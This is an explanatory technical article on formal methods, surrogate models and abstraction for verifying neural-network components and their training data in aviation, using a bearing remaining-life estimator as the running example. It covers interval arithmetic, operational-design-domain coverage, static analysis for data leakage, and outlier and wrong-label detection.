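# Surrogate models, abstraction and other formal methods for checking learned components and their training data during design

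## What are surrogate models and abstraction, and what are they used for during design?

A surrogate model is a simpler or faster model that engineers use in place of something slow, bulky or hard to analyse. The original may be a physical simulation, a large table, a neural network, or the process of training a network. Abstraction replaces exact values or behaviours with a simpler description that covers all of them and possibly more, such as "some number between 1 and 2". Designers of safety-critical products apply both to learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data.

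Learned components need such methods because the usual evidence that software is safe does not apply to them. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement and measure whether their tests exercise the whole program. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues that neither check helps with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and tests can easily exercise all of the code without uncovering unintended behaviour. Much of a network's behaviour comes from its training set, the examples engineers fit it to, so errors in those examples can cause faults in the product.

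### From requirements to a tested component

The supplier Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied, for example, a network that estimates how long bearings in airborne equipment will last. According to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's 2023 summary of the work, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground. Such estimates are useful because bearings often fail. In *Online Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on a Novel Degradation Indicator*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2018) attribute nearly half of motor failures in industry to worn rolling bearings.

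The network's input is a time window, which consists of readings from a set of sensors at several successive moments. Its output is one number, the bearing's remaining life. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes three versions of the network among the test problems of a yearly contest for proof tools. According to the paper, such predictions are useful because a workshop can service a part when its condition requires it instead of on a fixed schedule.

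*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development of a learned component into data management, learning, verification and deployment, starting from the system's requirements. Faults in the data can arise well before training, and some arise before data collection begins.

At the requirements stage, engineers write down what the estimator must do, how accurate its data must be, and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it must work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a function for aircraft takeoff. Its domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few records of takeoffs below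 sea level, so they limit the learned part to sea level and above. For a bearing, the domain might list load, speed and temperature. If the engineers forget temperature, nobody will check whether the records cover both hot and cold running, and the data will have a gap that no later test is designed to find. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) says that developers get too little guidance on how to draw up an ODD.

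Collection brings in the sensor readings and the labels, which are the correct answers the network has to reproduce. Sensors drift or drop out, and a database may mix units. No instrument measures remaining life, so engineers work out those labels backwards from a failure, and the labels depend on how failure is defined. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (2019) uses simulated aircraft engine records in which each training record runs up to the cycle at which the engine counts as defective. Kefalas defines remaining life at time *t* as the time until a condition index first leaves an operating envelope, with both the index and the envelope chosen by the user. If a bearing crosses the limit at hour 1,000, the reading from hour 800 gets the label 200. If a stricter limit puts the failure at hour 940, that label becomes 140, and every other label in the record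 also drops by 60.

Preparing the data can add faults as well as remove them. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA mentions filling a missing value with the average of the data as a normal repair. If the sensor dropped out during a burst of vibration, that repair replaces the most informative part of the record with an ordinary value. Engineers then split the data into a training set for fitting the network, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set kept for the end. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Time windows need care here, because two windows cut from the same bearing a minute apart are almost the same example.

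During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. A wrong label therefore moves the weights towards a wrong answer, which also affects the outputs for similar inputs. The next step is verification, for which Cofer lists three things to examine: how the network responds to inputs between the training examples, to small disturbances around those examples, and to inputs near the boundary of the ODD. Wrong labels in the test set can also make a bad network pass or a good one fail. When a network fails, the engineers go back to the data or the training settings, and EASA warns that doing so may spoil the test set, so that they need a new one. Once a network passes, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.

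### Requirements that a computer can check

Verification means checking whether a component meets its written requirements, while validation means checking whether the requirements and the product fit what the users need. For example, testing that the estimator errs by less than 50 hours is verification, and asking the maintenance planners whether 50 hours is close enough is validation. In machine learning, however, "model validation" means the repeated scoring of a network during training by the same team that trains it, as Ashmore and colleagues point out. The validation set is named after this machine learning usage.

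A specification states a requirement, such as "the estimate should not jump about", precisely enough for a computer to check. EASA's definition of a stable model can serve as one: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. Here x is an input, x′ is a slightly different input, f is the network, and δ and ε are limits that the engineers choose. For the bearing, it might require the estimate to change by less than 20 hours if no sensor reading changes by more than 5 percent. The property is called local stability when it concerns one particular x. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues report, the stability problems for this estimator involve changes of 5 to 40 percent in 2 to 16 input values. Other problems require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in certain ranges.

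A requirement usually covers the whole ODD, which is much harder to check than the neighbourhood of one point. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each global property of the bearing estimator with many local ones, centred on the points of the test set. Inputs far from every test point stay unchecked, and the paper leaves for future work the question of how well the local properties represent the global one.

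A formal method uses mathematical reasoning to establish whether a specification holds for every case it covers. Testing the estimator on 10,000 altered copies of a reading checks only those copies, while a formal proof of local stability covers the infinitely many copies that the 5 percent limit allows. If the property fails, a tool may find a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the specification.

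### Abstraction, starting with intervals

Interval arithmetic shows how a finite calculation can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose x lies somewhere in [1, 2]. Then 3x lies in [3, 6], and 3x − 1 lies in [2, 5]. Two multiplications and two subtractions have settled the matter for every x in the range. The other rules are just as short:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
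- k · [a, b] = [ka, kb] if k is zero or positive, and [kb, ka] if k is negative

Interval arithmetic can give a range wider than the true one. For x in [1, 2], the expression (3x − 1) − (2x + 1) simplifies to x − 2, so it lies in [−1, 0]. Calculating each bracket separately gives [2, 5] − [3, 5] = [−3, 2], which contains the true range but is five times as wide, because the calculation treats x as if it could take a different value in each bracket. Such a range is called an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every possible result and may also contain impossible ones. This one proves that the result stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5, although that is also true. Splitting the input range in half gives [−2, 0.5] for x in [1, 1.5] and [−1.5, 1] for x in [1.5, 2], which proves the bound of 1.5 but takes twice the arithmetic.

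A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic is sound. Checking only the two ends of the range is unsound because a function can exceed its end values in between. For example, x(3 − x) equals 2 at both x = 1 and x = 2 but reaches 2.25 halfway between them, so checking only the ends would wrongly "prove" a limit of 2. A method is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. A single pass of interval arithmetic is incomplete, as the limit of 1.5 showed.

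*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can automatically decide for every program whether it is correct. Tool builders must therefore ask for human help, restrict the kinds of program, or accept incompleteness and the false alarms that come with it. They are supposed to keep soundness, though it often depends on simplifying assumptions. For instance, a proof may hold for exact real numbers but ignore the rounding of a real computer. The scoring in Ladner and colleagues' contest also prioritizes soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

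Engineers can abstract a network's inputs, the network itself, its activations or its training set. An abstraction of the inputs might be the set of all sensor readings within 5 percent of a measured one. To abstract the network, engineers can merge parts of it into a smaller one whose output ranges contain everything the original can produce. An abstraction of the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, might record the range each one takes over the training data. An abstraction of the training set might treat all datasets that differ from the given one in at most ten labels as a single object. With 1,000 examples and two possible labels, there are more than 10²³ such datasets, far too many to train on one by one.

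### Four uses of a surrogate

An over-approximation includes every behaviour of the original, so any property that holds for all of those behaviours also holds for the original. A surrogate only resembles the original and may err in either direction. How much those errors matter depends on what the surrogate is for, and engineers use the term for models with at least four different purposes.

In aviation, a surrogate model is usually a fast replacement for a slow simulation or a large table. EASA defines it as a mathematical model that approximates the behaviour of a complex system, such as an engine or a wing structure. The best-known networks of this sort belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where 45 small networks replace a very large lookup table. Each takes five numbers about the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn advisories. Cofer remarks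 that machine learning is not strictly necessary for components like these and serves to save memory or computing time. They are easier to check because the original can still supply a reference answer for any input. EASA would ideally like test data to come from the real world, but it allows the test set for a surrogate to consist entirely of output from the detailed model it replaces.

A surrogate can also be a simple model that engineers fit to a dataset to judge the data. For example, a straight line relating vibration level to remaining hours is far too crude to put in a product, but it can show that one record lies 3,000 hours away from the trend. Somebody should then look at that record, because the fit alone is not enough to tell whether the record is wrong or the line is wrong at that point.

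During analysis, a simple model may replace the learned component or the sensors and machinery around it, as in two of the contest problems. In one, a small network approximates the flight dynamics of a quadrotor drone, so the proof tools don't have to handle the trigonometry in the real equations. In the other, an image-generating network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tools must prove that a classifier identifies them all correctly. The proof covers only images that the generator can make, and a real camera may produce others. Urban and Miné make the same point about simplified models in general, noting that a guarantee obtained on the model does not necessarily hold for what it represents.

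The remaining use is predicting how changes to the training data would affect the finished estimator. Engineers could test the effect of a doubtful record by deleting it, retraining and comparing the results, but doing this for each of 50,000 records would take far too long. A surrogate of the training process takes a description of the training set, such as which records it includes, and predicts how an output would change. EASA asks for evidence on this under the name "stability of the learning algorithm", and the disturbances it lists include replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors.

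### Outliers

Much of the work on data concerns outliers, which are examples that differ markedly from the rest. EASA uses the word more narrowly, for data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. In the wider sense, an outlier in the bearing records can have four causes, and each needs different treatment.

| Kind of outlier | Example in the bearing records | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
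| Measurement error | A loose sensor shows a vibration level that no bearing could survive | Correct or drop the reading, and check the sensor's other records |
| Wrong label | Ordinary readings from a nearly worn-out bearing, with 5,000 hours entered as the life left | Correct the label and keep the readings |
| Rare valid case | A bearing under heavy but permitted load wears out in a tenth of the usual time | Keep it, and look for more like it |
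| Example outside the ODD | Readings from a test rig at a speed the aircraft never reaches | Leave it out of training, after checking that the ODD is right |

The check in the last row matters because an ODD can be wrong. In the example from Kaakai and colleagues, heavier aircraft such as cargo planes can often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the function must cover these aircraft, records above Mach 0.4 are valid and the limit should be raised to Mach 0.5.

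Some errors produce values that look normal. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling mistake that changes a recorded altitude of 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet. The false value is well within the takeoff domain, and a network that receives it can produce a control setting meant for a different altitude. Both they and EASA call such a point an inlier and warn that it is hard to tell from good data. A filter that removes extreme values will not catch it.

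The same filter will remove good records. Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 bearings, of which 990 lasted between 4,000 and 6,000 hours and ten, all heavily loaded, failed at around 500. A common rule, which deletes anything more than three standard deviations from the average, would remove exactly those ten. The network would then train on no examples of rapid wear and would probably overestimate the life of a heavily loaded bearing by thousands of hours. If the engineers clean the test set by the same rule, the test will not reveal the problem, and measured accuracy may even rise. Deletion also discards usable readings that have a wrong label, and it hides evidence that a sensor is failing or that the ODD is too small. EASA's guidance accordingly describes keeping or capping outliers and only sometimes removing them, and it lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a source of dataset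 errors.

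## Which faults in a training set can be found by logical checks before training?

A logical check can find any fault that breaks a rule somebody has written down. A dataset is finite, so a computer can test every record, or every pair of records, and get an exact answer. Choosing the rules is hard because loose rules miss errors and strict ones reject rare valid cases.

### Rules for records and columns

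For the bearing records, six common requirements might become these rules:

| Requirement | Rule | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Speed lies between zero and the top speed in the ODD | A sensor dropout stored as −999 |
| Units | Every temperature has a unit, and the unit is °C | One supplier's file in °F |
| Relation between columns | Hours run plus hours left equals the hour of failure | A label copied from another bearing |
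| Monotonic trend | Accumulated wear never falls during one bearing's life | Rows in the wrong time order |
| No duplicates | No two rows share a bearing number and a time stamp | A file loaded twice |
| No contradictory labels | Rows with equal inputs have labels that agree within the labelling error | 2,000 hours entered for a reading that has 200 elsewhere |

Checking columns against each other can expose errors that look normal in a single column. If a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, the wrong value still passes the range rule for takeoff. But air pressure is about 940 hectopascals at 2,000 feet and about 470 at 20,000, so if the record also contains a pressure reading, a rule relating altitude to pressure will flag the error.

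Some rules hold only on average. A heavier load shortens a bearing's life, but individual bearings vary so much that a strict rule that no heavily loaded bearing may outlast a lightly loaded one would flag many correct records. Other rules hold exactly but miss faults that affect a whole record. If the engineers set the failure limit too loosely, every label in a record is too high by the same amount, but hours run plus hours left still equal the recorded hour of failure.

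If two identical readings have contradictory labels, such as 200 and 2,000 hours, one label may be wrong. Or the inputs may leave out something important, such as load, in which case both labels are right and no network could learn to tell the two bearings apart.

### A limit on slope

Exact duplicates are rare in sensor data, so a useful test must also compare inputs that are merely close. Physics often supplies a limit on how fast an output can change. Suppose the true output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and every recorded output is within e of the true one. Two true outputs then differ by at most L|x₁ − x₂|, and the two measurement errors add at most 2e, so any two correct samples satisfy

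|y₁ − y₂| ≤ L|x₁ − x₂| + 2e.

Setting x₁ = x₂ gives the rule against contradictory labels.

For example, let x be the load on a bearing as a fraction of its rated load, and y its temperature rise in degrees. Take L = 100 and e = 0. The temperature rises in the samples (0.40, 10) and (0.42, 16) may differ by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 degrees, but they differ by 6, so a measurement or an assumption is wrong. The test does not show which. Either temperature or either load could be wrong. L could also be too low, since a slope of 300 would allow both samples, or the thermometer could be off by 2 degrees, which would allow them as well.

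More samples can narrow things down. A third sample at (0.41, 11) is consistent with the first, because the two differ by 1 degree and the limit allows 1. It conflicts with the second, from which it differs by 5. Removing the second sample therefore clears every conflict, while removing the first does not. That makes the second sample the likelier culprit, although two faulty readings can agree with each other. (Fitting a simple model to all the data and ranking the samples by their distance from it takes this comparison further.)

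If every pair passes, at least one function, such as f(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + e + L|x − xᵢ|), obeys the slope limit and lies within e of every sample. No other test that relies only on L and e can therefore find a fault that this one misses. But the function may not be the true one, so faulty data can still pass. Adding 5 degrees to every temperature leaves the differences unchanged, and halving every temperature makes the test easier to pass.

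The test also weakens as the number of inputs grows. With one input scaled from 0 to 1, two random samples are about a third of a unit apart on average, and L = 100 allows their labels to differ by about 33 degrees. With 20 such inputs, the typical distance is about 1.8 and the allowance grows to about 180 degrees, which hardly any error would exceed. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a related problem, the "curse of dimensionality", in which adding features can leave all samples at similar distances from one another, which also makes learning harder.

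### Coverage of the operational design domain

Rules about values apply only to the records that exist. To find missing records, engineers can divide each factor in the operational design domain (ODD) into levels and check which combinations of levels, or cells, contain data. Three factors, such as load, speed and temperature, with ten levels each give 10³ = 1,000 cells. 50,000 records would be enough for 50 in every cell, and an empty cell is a definite gap unless the combination is physically impossible.

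With 20 factors there are 10²⁰ cells, and the same 50,000 records can fill at most five in every 10¹⁶ of them. A test rig that filled a million new cells every second would need about three million years to fill them all. Full coverage is therefore infeasible, and the share of filled cells is almost useless for judging whether the data are adequate.

T-way combinatorial coverage sets a smaller target. It requires every combination of levels for any t factors to appear somewhere in the data, regardless of the values of the other factors. Twenty factors with ten levels each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of levels, so two-way coverage requires 19,000 combinations. Three-way coverage requires 1,140,000. Each record covers one combination for every one of the 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a dataset of ordinary size can reach these targets if the engineers can choose the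 conditions. Records from normal service usually fall short because their factors are correlated. For instance, a bearing under heavy load tends to run hot, so few records will combine heavy load with a cold bearing.

A check of t-way coverage can miss faults that involve more than t factors. For example, suppose there are three factors with two levels each, and four records: one with light load, low speed and a cool bearing, and three in which exactly two of the factors are high. Every pair of levels appears, so two-way coverage is complete. But no record combines heavy load, high speed and a hot bearing, which may be where wear is fastest. Choosing t requires a judgement about how many factors have to act together to cause trouble. Choosing the levels also requires judgement, because a cell counts as covered even if its only record is in one corner of it.

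### Errors in the code that prepares the data

Good records can still become a bad training set if the program that cleans and splits them has a mistake. A common mistake is data leakage, in which information from the test data influences training and makes the test too easy. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) generated 200 samples with 10,000 random features and assigned each sample to one of two classes at random, so that no model could do better than 50 percent. Their program picked the 25 features that best matched the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. The trained model scored 76 percent on the test set because the program had used the test labels to help choose the features.

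A check of the finished tables may not reveal this, since every value in them can be valid. Static analysis instead examines the program's text without running it. Aviation already uses static analysis for ordinary software. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a static analyser that checks avionics programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory for deriving sound analyses by replacing a program's exact behaviour with an over-approximation.

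Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković apply the same theory to data preparation in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*. They define a program as free of leakage if changing any one row of the input can alter the training data or the test data, but never both. Their example program rescales four numbers to run from 0 to 1, then trains on the first two and tests on the last two. The input 3, 9, 9, 9 becomes 0, 1 for training and 1, 1 for testing. Changing the first number to 9 makes all four equal, and the program then turns each into 0. This single change alters both sets, so the program leaks. Splitting the data first and rescaling each half separately removes the leak.

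Trying every possible input would take forever, so the analysis follows a short description of each table through the program. The description consists of the source file, the column names, an interval of row numbers, and a flag for data that may be "tainted", meaning that values in one row may depend on other rows. Each kind of statement updates it:

- Reading a file gives all rows and no flag.
- Selecting rows or columns from an untainted table narrows the description.
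- Merging two tables combines their descriptions, and the result is tainted if either table was.
- Rescaling a table or computing an average sets the flag.

At the end, the analysis compares the descriptions of the training and test data. The program is free of leakage if they do not overlap and, when both come from the same file, neither has the flag. Suppose a programmer wants to split 1,000 rows at row 800 but writes one index too many, so that the training data are rows 0 to 800 and the test data are rows 800 to 999. The intervals share row 800, so the proof fails. Urban and colleagues found this mistake in a real notebook on heart disease data.

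They prove the analysis sound for a small language of table operations. The working tool covers only part of Python and can miss leaks when two names refer to the same table, which happened in 0.5 percent of the notebooks they examined. It can also raise false alarms because it treats every call that fills missing values as tainting, even though filling them with a fixed number mixes no rows. Yang and colleagues' tool treats the filling itself as harmless and checks where the number came from. If the number is the average of the whole file, test data has entered training through a repair that EASA regards as normal.

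#### What the tools found in real notebooks

Both groups tested their tools on Jupyter notebooks, documents in which code is written and run in separate cells. Urban and colleagues analysed 2,111 notebooks from four competitions on the website Kaggle and asked four data scientists at Microsoft to judge the alarms. Of the 27 alarms, 25 were real. Ten of the real alarms concerned tainted data, in 5 notebooks, and 15 concerned overlapping rows, in 11 notebooks. An earlier analysis in the same tool found only the ten cases of tainted data, because it could not analyse parts of a table.

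Yang and colleagues report a far higher rate, with leakage in 29.6 percent of 107,603 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub, and in 16.2 percent even of tutorials. Their rate is hard to compare with Urban and colleagues' because it includes notebooks that use the same test data repeatedly, which Urban and colleagues' definition does not cover. This was the most frequent problem Yang and colleagues found, at 18.5 percent. Urban and colleagues' tool may also have missed leaks that arise only over longer runs, since by default it followed runs of at most five cells, while the notebooks had 24 cells on average.

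The two tools also miss different faults. Yang and colleagues assume that an ordinary split has no shared rows and call overlapping splits "very rare", so their tool would miss the off-by-one mistake above. On 94 notebooks they had checked by hand, 40 of the tool's 41 reports were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. A report from such a tool is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that the code is clean. Reports also don't measure how much harm the leakage does. Yang and colleagues note that leakage through preprocessing often has only a marginal effect when the training and test data are very similar.

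For the bearing estimator, the most likely leak is near-identical windows from the same bearing in both the training set and the test set. Neither tool detects this. Yang and colleagues leave out such dependencies because detecting them requires knowing what the data mean, and Urban and colleagues leave them for later work. Here, a rule that no bearing number may appear in both sets is enough.

#### Data that the program never uses

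The opposite mistake is to leave data out by accident. Urban's lecture slides, *Static Analysis for Data Science* (2024), give two examples. A well-known 2010 economics paper on public debt and growth omitted part of its data from the analysis, and nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases went missing from England's official figures in 2020, reportedly because a laboratory's file exceeded a spreadsheet's row limit.

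Her small example is a program that reads a student's results in English, mathematics and science and decides whether the student passes. Two mistakes in variable names make the program ignore English and science, yet it runs without an error. She defines an input as unused if every outcome of the program remains possible whatever value that input takes. The analysis over-approximates the set of inputs that the program uses, so any input outside that set is certainly unused, but it may miss some unused inputs. In a bearing program, it could reveal that a temperature column never reaches training. It would not have caught the Covid-19 error if the spreadsheet dropped the rows before any analysed code ran, but comparing the number of rows before and after each transfer would have caught it.

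### Data that pass every rule

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent the conditions the component will meet. Suppose lightly loaded bearings make up 90 percent of a fleet but only 10 percent of the records, because the test laboratory preferred heavy loads, which wear bearings out sooner. Every value is correct, every cell has data, and the code is clean. If the network errs by 80 hours on lightly loaded bearings and by 20 on the others, its average error is 26 hours on a test set with the laboratory's mix, but 74 hours in service. The network would therefore appear to meet a 50-hour limit on average error that it would exceed in service.

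A dataset is complete if it covers the ODD, and representative if its proportions match those in operation. The rules above help with completeness, but they can establish representativeness only if somebody knows the proportions in operation, which are not in the dataset. EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to study such questions in a two-year project called MLEAP. The project's data team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence the two properties, such as the number of features and the way people label the data. It then tried out methods on small datasets, larger ones and finally aviation data.

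One method asks two things of each important feature: whether every class is present, and whether the classes have suitable proportions. The team applied it to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables, which hold about 94 million entries. It divided the distance to the other aircraft into four classes:

| Distance | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 feet | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 feet | 2.56% |
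| 1,001 to 2,000 feet | 0% |
| Above 2,000 feet | 94.87% |

The team gave the data full marks for containing all four classes, although its own count shows that one is empty. It then rejected the proportions and blamed its own arbitrary class limits, but declined to adjust them to fit the data, saying that experts in the subject should set them. The proportions may have a simpler explanation, because the counts are exact multiples of one thirty-ninth of the total, as they would be in a table with 39 distance values, two of them at or below 1,000 feet. In that case the percentages reflect where the table's designers placed its points and have little to do with how often aircraft come that close.

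In a set of air traffic radio recordings, women spoke in 25 percent of the samples. The reference figure for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians together was 4.9 percent, so the team judged the data unrepresentative. The share among pilots alone was 5.6 percent, close to the reference of about 5 percent, but among controllers it was 49.5 percent, against about 20 percent. Whether the data look representative therefore depends on how finely they are divided. The team found no reference figures for accents, so it could not make a proper comparison.

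A mismatch of this sort may not be a fault. A speech recogniser may need extra recordings of less common voices to understand them well, just as a life estimator may need more than ten heavily loaded bearings in a thousand. The MLEAP report describes a trade-off between matching real proportions and including enough rare cases, and says the ODD should state which balance the developers want. It also presents these results as demonstrations of the method, not as judgements of the datasets.

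The project team concludes that data quality management is still immature. Almost no tools address completeness or representativeness directly, and none that the team tested could isolate the effect of a single factor. Methods for classification were reasonably well developed, but those for tasks such as transcription were less so, and the trials on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. The team advises developers to combine several methods, before and after training, and never to rely on one. As a first step, it suggests asking developers to document how they assessed completeness and representativeness and why they chose those methods, so that experts can judge whether the reasoning is good enough.

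## How can a simple fitted model reveal outliers and wrong labels?

A record can pass every written rule and still disagree with the records around it. Engineers find such records by fitting a simple surrogate to the dataset and looking for examples that it predicts badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a simple model, such as a straight line.
2. For each example, fit the model to all the other examples and use it to predict the missing label.
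3. Rank the examples by the size of the error.
4. Send the largest errors to an expert, who decides whether to correct, drop or keep each record.

Step 2 leaves the example out because a wrong label pulls the fitted model towards itself, which makes its error look smaller. Fitting a separate model for each of 50,000 records may take too long, so engineers often split the data into, say, ten parts and predict each part from a model fitted to the other nine.

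### Five points and a straight line

Of the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 20), the first four lie exactly on y = 2x and the last is an outlier. The least-squares line for all five is y = 4x − 4, which predicts 16 at x = 5 and misses the outlier by 4. It also misses (4, 8) by 4, so the size of the error does not distinguish the outlier from a good point. Fitting the line without the outlier gives y = 2x, which predicts 10 at x = 5 and misses the outlier by 10.

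| Point | Error, line fitted to all five | Error, line fitted without the point | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (3, 6) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| (4, 8) | 4 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| (5, 20) | 4 | 10 | 0.6 |

Leverage is the distance the line moves at a point when that point's label moves by one unit. For a straight line fitted to n points with average input x̄, it is

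h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

At x = 5 this gives a leverage of h = 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6. The leave-one-out error equals the ordinary error divided by 1 − h, here 4/0.4 = 10, so it can be computed without refitting the line. Leverage is highest at the ends of the range, so the same labelling mistake produces a smaller ordinary error there than in the middle.

Leaving out one point at a time fails when two faults are similar, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the data contain a second faulty reading of 20 at x = 5. If either faulty reading is left out, the other still pulls the line to y = 4x − 4, and the omitted reading misses it by only 4. The largest error, 6.25, is now at the good point (4, 8), and the next largest, 5.9, is at (1, 2). An expert working down the list would check two good records before reaching a bad one. Leaving out both faulty readings together restores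 the error of 10, so engineers often leave out whole groups, such as everything from one sensor. This works only if the faults fall into groups the engineers thought of.

Now suppose the value of 20 is correct. Let x be the load on a bearing and y its rate of wear, and suppose the oil film breaks down at loads above 4, so that wear speeds up sharply. The five pairs of numbers are the same, so the last point still tops the list with an error of 10. A filter that deletes the top of the list would discard the only record of rapid wear. The deletion would look like a success because the four remaining points fit y = 2x perfectly, but the finished component would predict half the true rate of wear at a load of 5. An expert cannot tell from the size of the error whether the label is wrong or the bearing wears differently at high loads, but can find out, for example, by repeating the measurement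 at 5 and taking a new one at 4.5.

### Predictions with a variance, and readable rules

An error of 10 is more suspicious among many similar records than in a sparse region. A Gaussian process takes account of this by predicting a variance as well as a mean. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and engineers choose a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly two outputs vary together. At a new input x\*, the predictions are

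- mean: k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y
- variance: k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

Here y holds the known labels, K holds the value of k for every pair of known inputs, k\* holds its values between x\* and the known inputs, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. For example, suppose the output has a standard deviation of 10 before any data arrive, and there is one noise-free record. If the record's correlation with the new output is 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 3.1, so an error of 10 is more than three standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation falls only to 9.5, and the same error is unremarkable.

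The variance formula does not include the labels, so once the engineers have fixed k and σ², the variance shows where records are scarce but does not rise where the behaviour changes abruptly. A valid record just past such a change can therefore look like an error. Gaussian processes are also slow on large datasets. With 50,000 records, K has 2.5 billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations, so engineers use a sample or an approximation.

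A decision tree splits the records by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average label in each final group. People can read the resulting rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 bearings, ten of which failed early under heavy load, a tree might produce the rule "if the load exceeds 90 percent of the rating, expect about 500 hours". An engineer would recognise this as real wear and keep the ten records. A rule such as "if the file came from supplier B, multiply the life by 60" would suggest that somebody entered minutes as hours. In both cases the records have small errors because they have their own rule, so the expert has to read the rules as well as the list of errors. If every group must contain at least 20 records, the tree cannot isolate the ten bearings, and their errors stay large.

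### Checking class labels with held-out probabilities

When labels are classes, such as "healthy" or "worn", the surrogate predicts a probability for each class. A simple score for how suspicious a label is equals 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, calculate this score with logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees combined) and boosted trees, predicting the labels in each third of the data with models fitted to the other two thirds. They point out that wrong labels often lie near the boundary between classes, where correct labels also get low probabilities.

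Confident learning, a widely used refinement, gives each class its own threshold because a model may assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the steps. The threshold for "worn" is the average probability of "worn" that the model assigns to records labelled "worn". If the thresholds are 0.7 for "worn" and 0.9 for "healthy", a record labelled "healthy" with a probability of 0.75 for "worn" passes only the "worn" threshold and is flagged as a probable error. A record with a probability of 0.6 for "worn" passes neither threshold and is not flagged, although "worn" is the likelier class.

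The method then scales up the counts. If 800 of 1,000 records labelled "healthy" pass a threshold, and 40 of these pass the threshold for "worn", the estimated error rate is 40/800, or 5 percent. Applied to all 1,000 records, that rate gives an estimated 50 wrong labels, and one version of the method flags the 50 records with the lowest probability of "healthy". *Confident Learning* (2019) proves that such estimates are exact, apart from rounding, if the model's probabilities meet certain ideal conditions, which real models may not meet. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reported that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, did not match those that people recognised.

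#### How many wrong labels do the methods find?

Pickler and colleagues compared such detectors in 17 settings. They let each method flag as many records as there were wrong labels, then counted the wrong labels it missed. Because these two totals match, the share of wrong labels missed equals the share of flagged records that were false alarms. The table gives some of the results, using the version of confident learning described above with held-out predictions. The errors in the image sets are real, but the researchers created those in the two numerical datasets by changing labels at random.

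| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by the best method | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, small photographs, better labels | 9% | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10N, worse labels | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M, clothing photographs | 38% | 28% | 38% |
| Food-101N, food photographs | 19% | 33% | 45% |
| Letter recognition, table | 20% | 3% | 16% |
| Cardiotocography, table | 20% | 21% | 41% |

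The most consistent method averages a network's predictions over all of training and compares the recorded class with the highest-scoring other class. It holds no records out. Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels, so their early predictions still disagree with those labels. In most of the settings where Pickler and colleagues tried both, holding records out made the averaging methods worse, perhaps because each model then had less training data.

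The pattern of the errors affects detection as much as their number does. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, confident learning missed 14 percent of the wrong labels when the researchers spread the errors over all the classes. It missed 63 percent when all the mislabeled images in a class had the same wrong label. Real errors often follow this second pattern because people confuse similar things.

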